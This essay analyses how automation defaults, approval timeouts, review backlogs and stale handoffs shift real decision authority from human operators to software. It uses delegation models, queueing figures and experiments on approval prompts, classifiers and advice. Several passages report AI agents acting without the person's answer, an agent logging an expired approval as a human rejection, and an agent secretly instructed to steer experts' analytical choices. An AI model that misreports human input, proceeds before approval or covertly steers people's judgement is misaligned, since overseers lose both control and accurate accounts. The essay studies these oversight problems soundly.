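# How Automation Defaults and Stale Handoffs Shift Decisions Away from Human Operators

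## What it means for a decision to leave human hands

In many organisations, software now proposes or carries out decisions about refunds, benefit claims, flight controls and code changes while people supervise. The people in charge can lose control of the outcomes without anyone choosing to take it from them, in at least two ways. A default setting may decide the cases that nobody reviews. Or, after conditions have changed, the software may keep following a person's earlier instruction, or the person may keep relying on the software's earlier account of the situation.

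In a hypothetical refund system at an online shop, software reads each complaint, looks up the order and proposes a payment. The proposal appears on a screen in the customer service office, where any staff member may reject it. If nobody acts within ten minutes, the payment goes through.

Decision authority is the power to settle what happens in a given case. Formal authority is the right to decide, as assigned by law, policy or a job description. Real authority is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the formal right. The distinction comes from an economic model of delegation inside firms. The two can diverge simply because staff don't have time to check every case. Suppose software proposes 60 refunds an hour, company policy lets the two clerks on duty stop any of them, and a proper check takes four minutes. The clerks can check 30 an hour. The other 30 go out unread, and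 the clerks have only formal authority over those. If volume doubles before Christmas, 90 of the 120 refunds each hour go out unread, even though the policy hasn't changed and the clerks may still reject any refund.

A default is the setting or outcome that applies when nobody makes an active choice. The no-response rule is the default for cases where the human does not answer in time, and in this shop the rule is to pay. An override is a human action that replaces or reverses what the software proposed or did, such as a clerk stopping a payment or changing its amount. Recovering the money in the eleventh minute would also be an override, but a much more awkward one, because the shop would have to ask a customer to give it back.

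The shop's second problem is its handoffs. A handoff is a transfer between a person and software, in either direction, of a task, control or the information needed to decide. For example, a supervisor might tell the system during a postal strike to pay all claims for late parcels without showing them to staff. The strike ends in January, but the instruction is still in force in March. Or the software might show a clerk an order record it copied at nine in the morning. The missing parcel turns up at ten, and at eleven the clerk lets the refund through. Both handoffs are stale because someone or something still acts on an instruction, approval or picture of the situation that no longer matches current conditions. People lose decisions to an unread queue when they are absent or busy, but they can lose them to a stale handoff even when they are at the desk and paying attention.

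### Approve first, or veto in time

The ten-minute rule has a place on a scale that engineers have used for almost fifty years. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) presented the scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people and computers might divide the work of steering remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its ten levels run from a person doing the whole job to a computer acting without consulting anyone. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it carries out the action unless the person stops it. The 1978 version of level six gave the person plenty of time to do so, but Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) allowed only a restricted time when they restated the scale for automation in general in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

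Levels five and six can look almost the same to the person at the screen, who sees a proposal and a button in either case, but they differ in what happens if that person does nothing. The shop's 30 unread refunds each hour stay unpaid under an approve-first rule and are all paid under a veto window, even if the staff, the software and everyone's opinions are identical.

Parasuraman and colleagues also split automation into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out), each of which can be automated to a different level. A single level for the whole system can therefore be misleading. The refund clerks can veto a payment, but the software alone gathers and analyses the facts they would base a veto on, and a stale order record enters the process at that stage.

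AI coding agents, which use language models to write and run code over many steps, provide current examples of both designs. Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, drafts a plan before it starts coding. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, Devin waits thirty seconds for feedback by default and then proceeds, but a user can click a button to make it wait for approval. Jules, a Google agent, also shows its plan first, but Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* warns that if the user navigates away, a timer will eventually approve the plan. Google presents this as a convenience, which it is for someone who wanted the work to continue.

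An approve-first design also has a no-response rule, and that rule favors one outcome. In an example workflow from Temporal, whose software runs long-lived processes, an agent pauses before a risky action and can wait hours or days for a response. If a time limit runs out, the workflow cancels the action. That seems right for deleting a database, but in the refund shop the same rule would turn a backlog into refusals that no clerk had decided on. Something similar has happened on a small scale in Cursor, an AI code editor. In a thread on its forum, *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a user complained that the agent had reported a rejection the user never made. A reply explained that approvals for switching modes expire after 15 seconds, and that if this happens while the user is in another window, the agent receives the lapse as a rejection.

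How often these rules apply depends on how often the software stops for approval. An approval prompt is a request that a person allow one specific action before the software takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pauses at each prompt until it receives a response. A permission mode is the setting that determines which actions an AI agent may take without approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six for Claude Code. Manual mode lets the agent only read files without approval, while a bypass mode, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines, allows nearly every action. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a similar setting for its Codex agent, an approval policy that determines when Codex pauses.

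Whoever sets the default permission mode determines how many approval prompts most users will ever see. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans to a mode in which a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The mode in which a person reviews actions still has the value "default" in configuration files. Cognition, in its announcement of Devin 2.1, said the agent would wait for approval when it was unsure of its plan and otherwise go ahead. The software's own estimate of its confidence therefore determines which plans a person reviews, and a wrong plan goes ahead without approval if the software is confident in it.

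### A test for whether authority has moved

A decision is still in human hands if a different human judgement would have changed the outcome and someone had the time, information and means to act on that judgement. This is true however much of the work the software did. If either condition fails, real authority has moved elsewhere, regardless of what is written in the policy.

A decision can leave human hands because the time to make it runs out. In July 2026 a developer described, in *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), how the agent asked which of several approaches to take, then chose one and began work while the developer was still thinking. This happened three times in one day because a new rule made Claude Code continue by itself after 60 seconds without an answer. A different answer would have changed the work, but time ran out before the developer had decided. Anthropic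 soon reversed the rule, so questions now wait unless the user opts into a timeout. For users who do, Tsukuboshi reports in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that the agent adopts whichever option was pre-selected when time ran out.

Thariq, the engineer responsible, wrote that unanswered questions had been blocking long jobs, and that the change should have been opt-in and in the changelog. He also wrote that he had not really meant the question feature as a safety gate, although some users had come to rely on it as one. In practice, those users had a kind of authority that nobody had formally given them, which made it easy to remove by accident. An engineer fixing a stalled job had no particular reason to think he was affecting anyone's control over decisions.

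A person can have enough time to stop a decision but lack the information to know that they should. The clerk who approved the refund on a two-hour-old record could have stopped it with one click, so the answer to the first question is yes. But the answer to the second is no, because nothing on the screen showed that the parcel had arrived. Cognition cautions that Devin's initial search of a codebase may miss very recent changes, though the agent can look more deeply later in planning. A user who approves an early plan based on that search may be in the same position as the clerk.

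As for means, a bug report on Cursor's forum, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, describes a question panel that stayed open after its timer had expired. The user could still pick an answer and submit it, but the agent ignored it. Here the answer to the first question is already no, but anyone watching would have thought the user was making a decision.

The test is harder to apply than it sounds because it concerns something that did not happen. Logs record outcomes, sometimes wrongly, as when an expired approval is logged as a human rejection. To know whether a clerk could have stopped a payment, one has to know how long the case was open, what the clerk could see and whether the stop button worked.

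### Delegation, automation bias and loss of skill

Three familiar things resemble a shift in authority and often turn up alongside one.

Deliberate delegation is the most respectable way for a decision to leave human hands, because someone knowingly chose it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines it for AI agents as a sequence of decisions about who does a task, which also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability and makes roles and boundaries clear. A Claude Code user who reads about the classifier and turns it on has delegated. It is less clear whether a user whose sessions start with it on has done so. Anthropic shows a notice the first time this happens, and anyone can switch back, so the user can choose and has at least some of the information, but dismissing a notice is rather weak evidence of a choice. Delegation can also outgrow the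 decision that created it. The paper borrows the idea of a span of control from management theory, where it means the number of subordinates one manager can supervise effectively, and applies it to the number of AI agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with few enough errors. Someone who knowingly took on five agents and now has fifty has delegated to the first five, but the rest may be running on defaults.

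Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, and it can occur even when a person has every opportunity to intervene. One way to distinguish it from a real loss of authority is to imagine giving a fresh, sceptical reviewer the same screen and the same time per case. If the new reviewer stops the wrong refunds, the problem was the previous reviewer's habit. If wrong refunds still go out because the queue is too long or the record is out of date, the reviewer's position had already lost control over the decision. In practice, each problem reinforces the other. A reviewer whose objections never change anything has little reason to keep looking for errors, and an employer who sees no objections has little reason to pay for slow review.

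Loss of skill happens more slowly. People who only monitor a task get worse at doing it, and after some years a clerk may no longer be able to tell a sound claim from a doubtful one without the software's suggestion. This is a training problem while the shop still employs somebody who can, and that person can reach the case in time. Once nobody can, the second question fails for lack of information, because no one can form the judgement that would have changed the outcome. A shift in who decides can also come first and cause the loss of skill, because clerks whose vetoes always arrive too late get no practice in using them.

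### Two hard cases

A manager at the refund shop decides that claims under €20 are not worth a clerk's time and sets the system to pay them automatically. Each refund taken alone fails the test, because no clerk sees the claim and so no clerk's opinion could change it. But the manager's judgement settled the whole class of small claims. Had the manager thought differently, the limit would have been €10 or there would have been none, and the manager had the time, figures and access needed to make either choice. This is a sensible use of delegation, in which authority moved on purpose from the clerks to another person, the manager.

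That answer depends on facts that can change. If the €20 limit had come with the software and the manager had never opened the settings page, the same payments would go out, but nobody at the shop would have decided on them. Or suppose a customer discovers the limit and files four €19 complaints instead of one for €76. If the manager can see this happening in a monthly report, the rule is still the manager's. If there is no report, or if the manager has left and the successor does not know the rule exists, the rule has become a stale handoff. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the level of oversight should match the task rather than stay fixed. For a standing rule like this one, that means someone with the power to change it has to review it from time to time.

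In the other case, a reviewer has approved 2,000 refunds in a row, and all 2,000 proposals were right. By the test, she still has authority over the refunds, although she has had no reason to override the software. She had four minutes for each claim, the records were current and the reject button worked, so if she had judged any claim to be unfounded, the shop would not have paid it. Whether the shop needs her is a separate question about cost and error rates, and it might well find that it does not.

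Suppose one reviewer checks 2,000 refunds proposed by software and approves them all, while her colleague approves another 2,000 without reading any. Their records will look identical until the software proposes something wrong. A manager who sees 4,000 approvals and no rejections could reasonably decide that ten seconds per claim is enough. That limit would change little for the colleague, but the careful reviewer would no longer have time to check anything. She would lose her real authority over the decisions, and the log would look the same as before.

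## Models of why authority moves

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). The paper models a boss who can overrule a subordinate at any time but often has good reason not to. Its explanation does not require the boss to be careless or the subordinate to act in bad faith.

### The better-informed party decides

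In the model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) can carry out one project or none. There are at least three candidate projects, which all look alike at the start. At least one would be so bad for the principal that she would rather do nothing than choose blindly, and the same is true for the agent. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. If the agent's favourite goes ahead instead, she gets αB on average, where the fraction α measures how well his interests match hers.

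The principal and the agent each make an effort to learn what every project is worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e, and whoever fails learns nothing. If the agent knows, he proposes his favourite. If the principal also knows, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her, whatever he proposed. If she doesn't know, she approves his proposal, because it is worth αB to her on average, while she can't tell the alternatives apart and one of them may be a disaster. Her expected payoff, before the cost of her effort, is EB + (1 − E)eαB, and the agent has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

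In the refund shop, the clerks are the principal and the software is the agent. The software has a proposal for every claim, so e is 1. In an ordinary hour the clerks can check half the claims, so E is one half, and it falls to a quarter when volume doubles.

Better proposals also reduce checking, even without a backlog. The principal's gain from learning the answer is (1 − αe)B. When e is 1, this gain is a tenth of B if α is 0.9 and a hundredth of B if α is 0.99. Once proposals are good enough, checking them is therefore no longer worth the clerk's time.

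The ratifying result assumes that the agent's favourite proposal is never worse for the principal than doing nothing, which may not hold. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one of the likely proposals would cost her money, she can refuse to ratify until the agent gives her evidence that it isn't the one being proposed. This works only with "hard" information, which she can verify. For a refund clerk, a carrier's delivery record is hard information, while the software's statement that a claim is genuine is soft. Explanations and confidence scores are often soft too, and *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that they have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. The paper treats approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence, ask for more checks and has real power to override.

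Aghion and Tirole think some loss of control is worthwhile, because a subordinate whose boss keeps overruling him stops looking for good projects. In their model, a firm does best when it gives the boss slightly too many subordinates, since an overloaded boss can't interfere much. This part of the argument applies poorly to refund software, which makes the same number of proposals whether the clerks overrule one in ten or nine in ten. A shop that overloads its clerks saves on wages but gets no extra initiative from the software.

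They also work out how long a principal should investigate before approving anyway, when each day of delay costs a day's profit. She should stop sooner if the product has a short life or if she trusts the agent. As an invented example, suppose α is one half, she finds the answer at a steady rate of once per four days of investigation, and interest doesn't matter. She should then investigate a product with a ten-day life for up to six days before approving it, and one with a five-day life for up to one day. If α were 0.8, she should approve even the ten-day product without investigating.

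An approve-on-timeout rule resembles this calculation, but in the model the principal sets the deadline herself, based on her own stakes. In the Claude Code case of July 2026, Anthropic set the 60-second deadline and the developer bore the consequences.

### What a good AI does to the person beside it

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a company's choice between letting a human or an AI decide. It assumes that the AI's choices match the company's interests better than the human's do. The human can learn what the options are worth, but needs a reason to make the effort. The company must therefore weigh the AI's better-aligned choices against the human's motivation to learn. A company that wants the human's effort is more likely to let the human decide, invests less in making the AI reliable, and may adopt a biased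 AI. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) described the risk of relying on the AI as people falling asleep at the wheel.

A sketch using Aghion and Tirole's equations, with the AI in the boss's place, shows how it can make sense to want a less reliable AI. The sketch is simplified, uses invented numbers, and ignores the costs of effort and of the AI. The AI finds the best answer for the company in some share of cases. The clerk prefers a different answer, which is worth 80% as much to the company, and values the company's best answer half as much as their own. With no AI, the clerk would learn the answer in 80% of cases. If the AI has the final word, the clerk's answer is used only when the AI has none, and vice versa.

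| Cases the AI can answer | AI decides: clerk knows | AI decides: value to company | Clerk decides: clerk knows | Clerk decides: value to company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 64% | 80% | 64% |
| 20% | 64% | 61% | 72% | 63% |
| 50% | 40% | 66% | 60% | 68% |
| 90% | 8% | 91% | 44% | 86% |

An AI that can answer 20% of cases leaves the company slightly worse off than no AI, because the clerk investigates fewer claims. If the AI can answer 50% of cases, the company does better when the clerk keeps the final word. At 90%, it does better when the AI decides. A biased AI can help by giving the clerk more reason to investigate. If the AI could answer 50% of cases but its answers were useless to the clerk, a clerk with the final word would lose more by not investigating, and would know the answer in 80% of cases instead of 60%.

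In the bottom row, the AI can't answer one case in ten, and those cases go back to a clerk who now knows the answer 8% of the time. The company may have chosen to let the AI decide the other nine, but it probably didn't intend to leave the clerk so poorly prepared for the tenth. A series of software upgrades could also lead to the same arrangement without anyone reconsidering who should decide.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes continually reconsidering how much authority an AI has. The final decision is a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and that of an independently validated process, and the weight changes with the evidence. The AI's stated confidence does not count as proof of reliability. In Dixon's simulations, this policy scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a simpler rule that pulled decisions towards the validated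 process scored best when the AI stayed poor. Averaging suits investment portfolios, where Dixon also tested the policy using historical market data. It is harder to apply to a code change, which must be either accepted or rejected. The method also needs a validated alternative, and if that alternative is a clerk's judgement, the clerk has to stay in practice.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to measure how much a person contributes to a system's outcomes on average. They find that the human share is often low even when the person performs major functions. Their measure differs from a test of whether someone could have changed the outcome. The careful reviewer with 2,000 correct approvals passes that test even though she changed nothing. They assume that conditions stay the same over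 time and leave out timing, which affects both queues and stale handoffs.

### Two hundred proposals an hour

Suppose software sends 200 proposals an hour to one reviewer, who needs three minutes for each. That is 600 minutes of work every hour, so she reviews 20 proposals and the no-response rule settles the other 180. Naito (2026) states in *Flow-by-Flow* that, for review to be substantive, the number of items times the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time.

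The two obvious rules for handling a proposal when the reviewer doesn't respond lead to very different outcomes over a day. The figures below assume that 2% of proposals are wrong, that the reviewer catches every wrong one she sees, and that the cases she reviews are a representative sample of all proposals.

| After eight hours | Approve on timeout | Hold on timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals the reviewer checked | 160 | 160 |
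| Proposals carried out unread | 1,440 | 0 |
| Proposals still waiting | 0 | 1,440 |
| Wrong proposals carried out | about 29 | 0 |
| Sound proposals delayed | 0 | about 1,411 |

Holding a proposal keeps the decision with the reviewer, since nothing happens until she acts. Cancelling it on timeout, as in Temporal's example, would take the decision away from her. But at 20 an hour, she needs 72 hours, or nine working days, to clear the 1,440 waiting proposals. By the end of a five-day week there are 7,200, and a new proposal at the back of the line will wait nine weeks.

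The hold rule delays 49 sound proposals for each wrong one it stops. The people waiting will complain, but nobody will notice the mistakes it prevents. The manager can hire more reviewers, cut each check to 18 seconds, or change the rule from hold to approve, which empties the queue at once and has no immediate downside. The engineer behind Claude Code's 60-second rule was responding to similar pressure from stalled jobs.

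Shortening checks can also make them less reliable. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners given fewer hours per application after a promotion searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents that were less valid on average. Ten reviewers would not be quite enough either. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team reviewing AI output that arrives at irregular times. Waits in the model grow without limit once the arriving work equals the team's capacity. Below that point, they rise with the ratio of used to spare capacity, which is 9 at 90% load and 19 at 95%.

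A reviewer may also start approving drafts unread while a hold rule still requires her approval for every action. Bartolucci and Vivo consider reviewers who can see warning signs in a draft and check it only if the likely benefit justifies delaying the rest of the queue. As the queue gets more congested, each minute of checking causes more delay, so the reviewer lets riskier drafts through unread. In one of their worked examples, risky drafts became more common and the threshold for checking rose from about an 11% chance of error to about 33%. At the higher threshold, a reviewer would approve a draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong without reading it.

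Approving on timeout can create a new backlog, because mistakes lead to complaints and repairs. If 2% of the 180 unread proposals are wrong and each takes 20 minutes to fix, an hour of automatic approvals creates 72 minutes of repair work. Bartolucci and Vivo show that such repairs can slow a team down even when the average task takes less time. In their example, AI cuts the human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but tasks wait longer unless the team is already fairly busy, because an occasional long repair delays everything behind it.

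These numbers change a lot if the reviewer doesn't see a representative sample. If a screening program sent her the riskiest tenth of proposals, and that tenth contained 80% of the errors, she would see about 26 of the day's 32 wrong proposals instead of three. Approving the rest on timeout might then be reasonable. But the screening program would determine which proposals a person can decide, and somebody would have to check the proposals it leaves out.

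Hiring more reviewers helps less if volume keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the work grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. He recommends limiting what enters the queue, but he is writing about institutions such as patent offices and courts, which can't control how much people send them. A company that runs its own agents can cap their proposals at 20 an hour per reviewer, although it may not want to lose the other 180 proposals.

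### How long an approval stays good

While a proposal waits, the information behind it gets older. Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* studies how copies of web pages, like those a search engine keeps, go out of date. If a page changes at random at a steady average rate, the chance that a copy is still accurate falls exponentially with the copy's age.

The same formula can illustrate how an approval goes out of date. If relevant conditions change at rate r per hour, the probability that an approval still fits them after d hours is exp(−rd). With r = 0.1, or one relevant change every ten hours on average, that probability is about 90% after one hour, 45% after eight hours and 9% after 24 hours.

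This assumes that changes happen independently and at a constant rate, that any relevant change makes the approval wrong, and that conditions never change back. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that random change described web pages well in data from 270 websites over four months, but approvals may behave differently. In the refund shop, parcels arrive mostly by day. The end of a postal strike makes every approval for a late parcel stale, so the errors would come all at once, without a gradual decline that people could notice first.

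Staleness and queues make each other worse. Under the hold rule, the last proposal of the first day waits 72 working hours. Even if conditions change only during working hours, the chance that its original facts are still true is exp(−7.2), or less than one in a thousand. The hold rule reserves the decision for the reviewer, but unless the software refreshes the record, she will almost certainly be using outdated facts.

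For a standing instruction, such as the one to pay all late-parcel claims, the useful figure is the share of time it fits. With r = 0.1, an instruction fits about 69% of the time if someone reviews and corrects it every eight hours, 80% if they do so about every four and a half hours, and 95% if they do so hourly. Cho and Garcia-Molina also found that refreshing the fastest-changing items most often is sometimes a mistake, because they go out of date again almost immediately and the effort may do more good elsewhere. An instruction about fast-changing conditions probably needs a check each time the software acts on it.

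### Between the check and the use

Software engineers call the gap in which an approval goes stale "time of check to time of use". MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that checks the state of something before using it, although the state can change in between. In one of its examples, a program with administrator rights checks that a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. If an attacker replaces the file with a link to another file after the check, the program opens that other file with its administrator rights, even though the check itself worked correctly.

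Human approval can fail in the same way, but over hours instead of milliseconds and without an attacker. The clerk's click is the check, and the payment is the use. The contents of an approved item can also change while its name stays the same. A developer who allows an agent to run a script called "deploy" has in effect allowed whatever the script contains when it runs, including any lines the agent added after the developer looked at it.

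MITRE recommends precautions including shortening the gap between check and use, locking the resource before the check, and checking again afterwards. A shop can lock an order record while a refund is pending, but that doesn't stop the missing parcel from turning up. Its software can compare the facts again just before paying and return the case to a clerk if something relevant has changed. Whoever lists the relevant facts then decides which changes a clerk will hear about. MITRE's most basic advice is not to check before use, which wouldn't remove the problem but would reduce the false sense of security a check gives.

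Another approach is to give authority to whichever part of the system has fresher information. Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff (2026), in *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems*, simulated two automated vehicles sent to the same transfer point. An outdated update in the central control system wrongly showed the point as ready. With authority fixed in advance, both vehicles committed to the transfer and got stuck after 12 seconds. When the first vehicle instead took over the decision as it approached, its sensor data corrected the central system's information, the second vehicle waited, and both completed their transfers.

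Markaj and colleagues ran only one scenario, set the thresholds by hand, and moved authority between two pieces of software. A person can't always take over as quickly as software can, because they may need several minutes to understand the case. When neither side has a reliable picture, their system stops and waits for clearance. If that clearance has to come from a person, the system is in effect applying the hold rule, and the case joins the queue.

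### The numbers the models need

None of these models can show how often people lose decisions in these ways. The 200 proposals, the three-minute checks and the ten hours between changes are invented. With other plausible values, the reviewer would keep up easily and the facts would hardly ever go stale. Naito calls his capacity condition an uncalibrated hypothesis. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that systematic evidence on real authority is hard to find. They suggest counting how often bosses overrule subordinates, but warn that this count misses proposals that subordinates never made because they expected a refusal.

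The models also make overlapping predictions. A 98% approval rate could reflect a principal who sensibly trusts a good agent, a clerk who has stopped investigating because the AI usually has the answer, or a reviewer with 18 seconds per case. Approval rates alone, from companies that run AI agents, can't distinguish these cases.

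## Experiments on defaults, approval prompts and suggested answers

Experimenters can learn more than the approval rate by planting errors among the proposals and seeing which ones a reviewer stops. This is called a seeded test, and the share of planted errors that the reviewer stops is the catch rate.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic published a large seeded test of approval prompts in August 2026, in the article that announced Claude Code's new default permission mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but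 not which behaviour mattered.

Testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The classifier that reviews actions in the new default mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. These included 800 that testers had approved and 137 that testers had also blocked. Testers blocked 6 commands that the classifier allowed, and both allowed the remaining 110.

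| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company could run the classifier first and have a person review whatever it lets through. In this sample, the testers would have stopped 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They would have stopped about 16 if their misses were unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people too. But a person who reviewed only what the classifier let through would answer far fewer prompts and might read each one more carefully.

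The number of prompts did seem to matter. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Boredom or habit is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic's article doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random time. If it didn't, some of the drop could be because people who click through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

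These testers could still decide for themselves, since the command was on the screen and they could refuse it. The classifier, a rough stand-in for a fresh, sceptical reviewer of the same case, stopped most of the commands they approved. That points to automation bias more than to an impossible workload, though the comparison is a little unfair to the testers. A model can read a long command in moments, while someone with a coding task to finish may feel they don't have time to.

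It is hard to say how well the 13.6% figure describes developers on their own machines. Testers lost nothing by approving the deletion of a folder, and they may have assumed that everything in the workspace was disposable, in which case approving the command was hardly a mistake. Developers with their own files at risk would probably be more careful. On the other hand, the testers should have been more alert because they knew they were being evaluated and met a dangerous command every session, probably more often than most developers do.

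The catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms. A reviewer who refused every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones while also blocking every safe one. Anthropic's article gives no false-alarm rate for either side of this experiment. It also doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they happened to be ones the classifier is good at catching.

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it makes both the agent and the classifier, and its customers get more out of an agent that stops less often. Favourable test design is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points, but an outside group should still repeat the study. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that the classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but pointed out that it would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.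 He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads.

### When the suggested answer is wrong

A radiologist who sees a suggested diagnosis must still give their own, whereas a person at an approval prompt only has to say yes or no. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested whether having to give a diagnosis keeps radiologists thinking. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging, after seeing a rating for each that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

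| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases with misleading suggestions wrong. The gaps overstate the harm somewhat, because the left-hand column includes cases in which a correct suggestion prevented an error the radiologist would have made alone. Unaided accuracy probably lay between the two columns. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and a real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would soon lose its users' trust.

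*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares people's accuracy under misleading advice with their own baseline. In an art task for non-experts, misleading advice cut accuracy from 51.2% to 34.0%. In a dermatology task for professionals, it cut accuracy from 51.0% to 43.9%. When the advice was wrong, the dermatology group kept a correct answer about 85% of the time, compared with 67% for the art group. But when their own answer was wrong and the advice was right, the dermatology group switched only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the art group.

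The professionals may have been more stubborn as well as more discerning. In the art task, the people who did best when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was correct. An employer who hired reviewers only for how often they catch errors could end up with people who simply distrust the software, and would lose most of its benefit.

Adding an explanation can make people follow an AI's recommendations more often without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Participants in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) overrode 35.1% of the AI's wrong recommendations, on average, and followed 81.6% of its right ones. When the AI also showed the outcome it predicted, they overrode only 29.1% of the wrong recommendations and followed 83.8% of the right ones. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so overall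 accuracy didn't change.

People can also override AI advice too often. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) studied whether people reject good advice because they care how they look to others, even when no money depends on it. Participants had authority over the answer and knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. The group with this concern followed its recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and the group's accuracy fell by 2.7 points to 78.2%. These two differences would be consistent if the answers people substituted were right only about 25% of the time. Each switch would then lower accuracy by 60 points on average, and 60% of 4.5 is 2.7.

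*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In real-world pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always edited them before sending. These edits don't prove that the clinicians checked the medical content, since a doctor may shorten a long greeting and leave a wrong dose in the next paragraph. A test with known errors planted in some of the drafts could show whether doctors catch them, which a count of edits can't.

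### When neither answer is wrong

In much expert work, two competent people could reasonably choose differently, so there is no error to catch. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that in such work the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the important decisions. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin behind that post, tested this assumption in a randomised trial.

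Fifty specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. According to 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, about 40% of members had enrolled, and the board wanted to know whether the service raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%. The cooperative would expand the service if it did and close it otherwise.

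The board hadn't defined productivity, so each analyst had to make four choices along the way:

- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost;
- compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels after statistical adjustment;
- estimate the effect on enrolled farms, or on the whole membership;
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more.

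Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice. The agent received its side in hidden instructions. It had to argue honestly, leave the data alone and give way if the evidence clearly pointed the other way. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that no participant suspected the agent's views were assigned.

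The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. A coin flip set that side regardless of what the analyst preferred, so the figure would have been about 50% if the agent had made no difference. The share of analysts who chose a given option was 72 percentage points higher when their agent favoured it than when their agent favoured the other option.

If no analyst picked an option just to defy the agent, those figures mean that the coin flip determined about 72 of every 100 choices. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option however the coin landed, and the agent agreed by chance in about half of them, or 14. Adding those 14 to the 72 gives the 86.

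The agent's assigned side made a smaller difference to the final recommendation, 17 points, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.069). The coin flips still seem to have affected the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's sides on the analytical choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. KIberblick notes that the analysis plan was registered only after the first 17 participants had started.

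Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, points out that an analysis can have correct code and calculations and still depend on choices its author barely considered. A colleague who checked one of these reports for mistakes would have found nothing wrong with the choice of yield per hectare. The analysts' accounts wouldn't have helped much either. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

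These analysts pass the test of whether a decision is in human hands, since they could have chosen otherwise at every step. But the test doesn't cover where a person's judgement came from, and here a coin flip had usually determined it.

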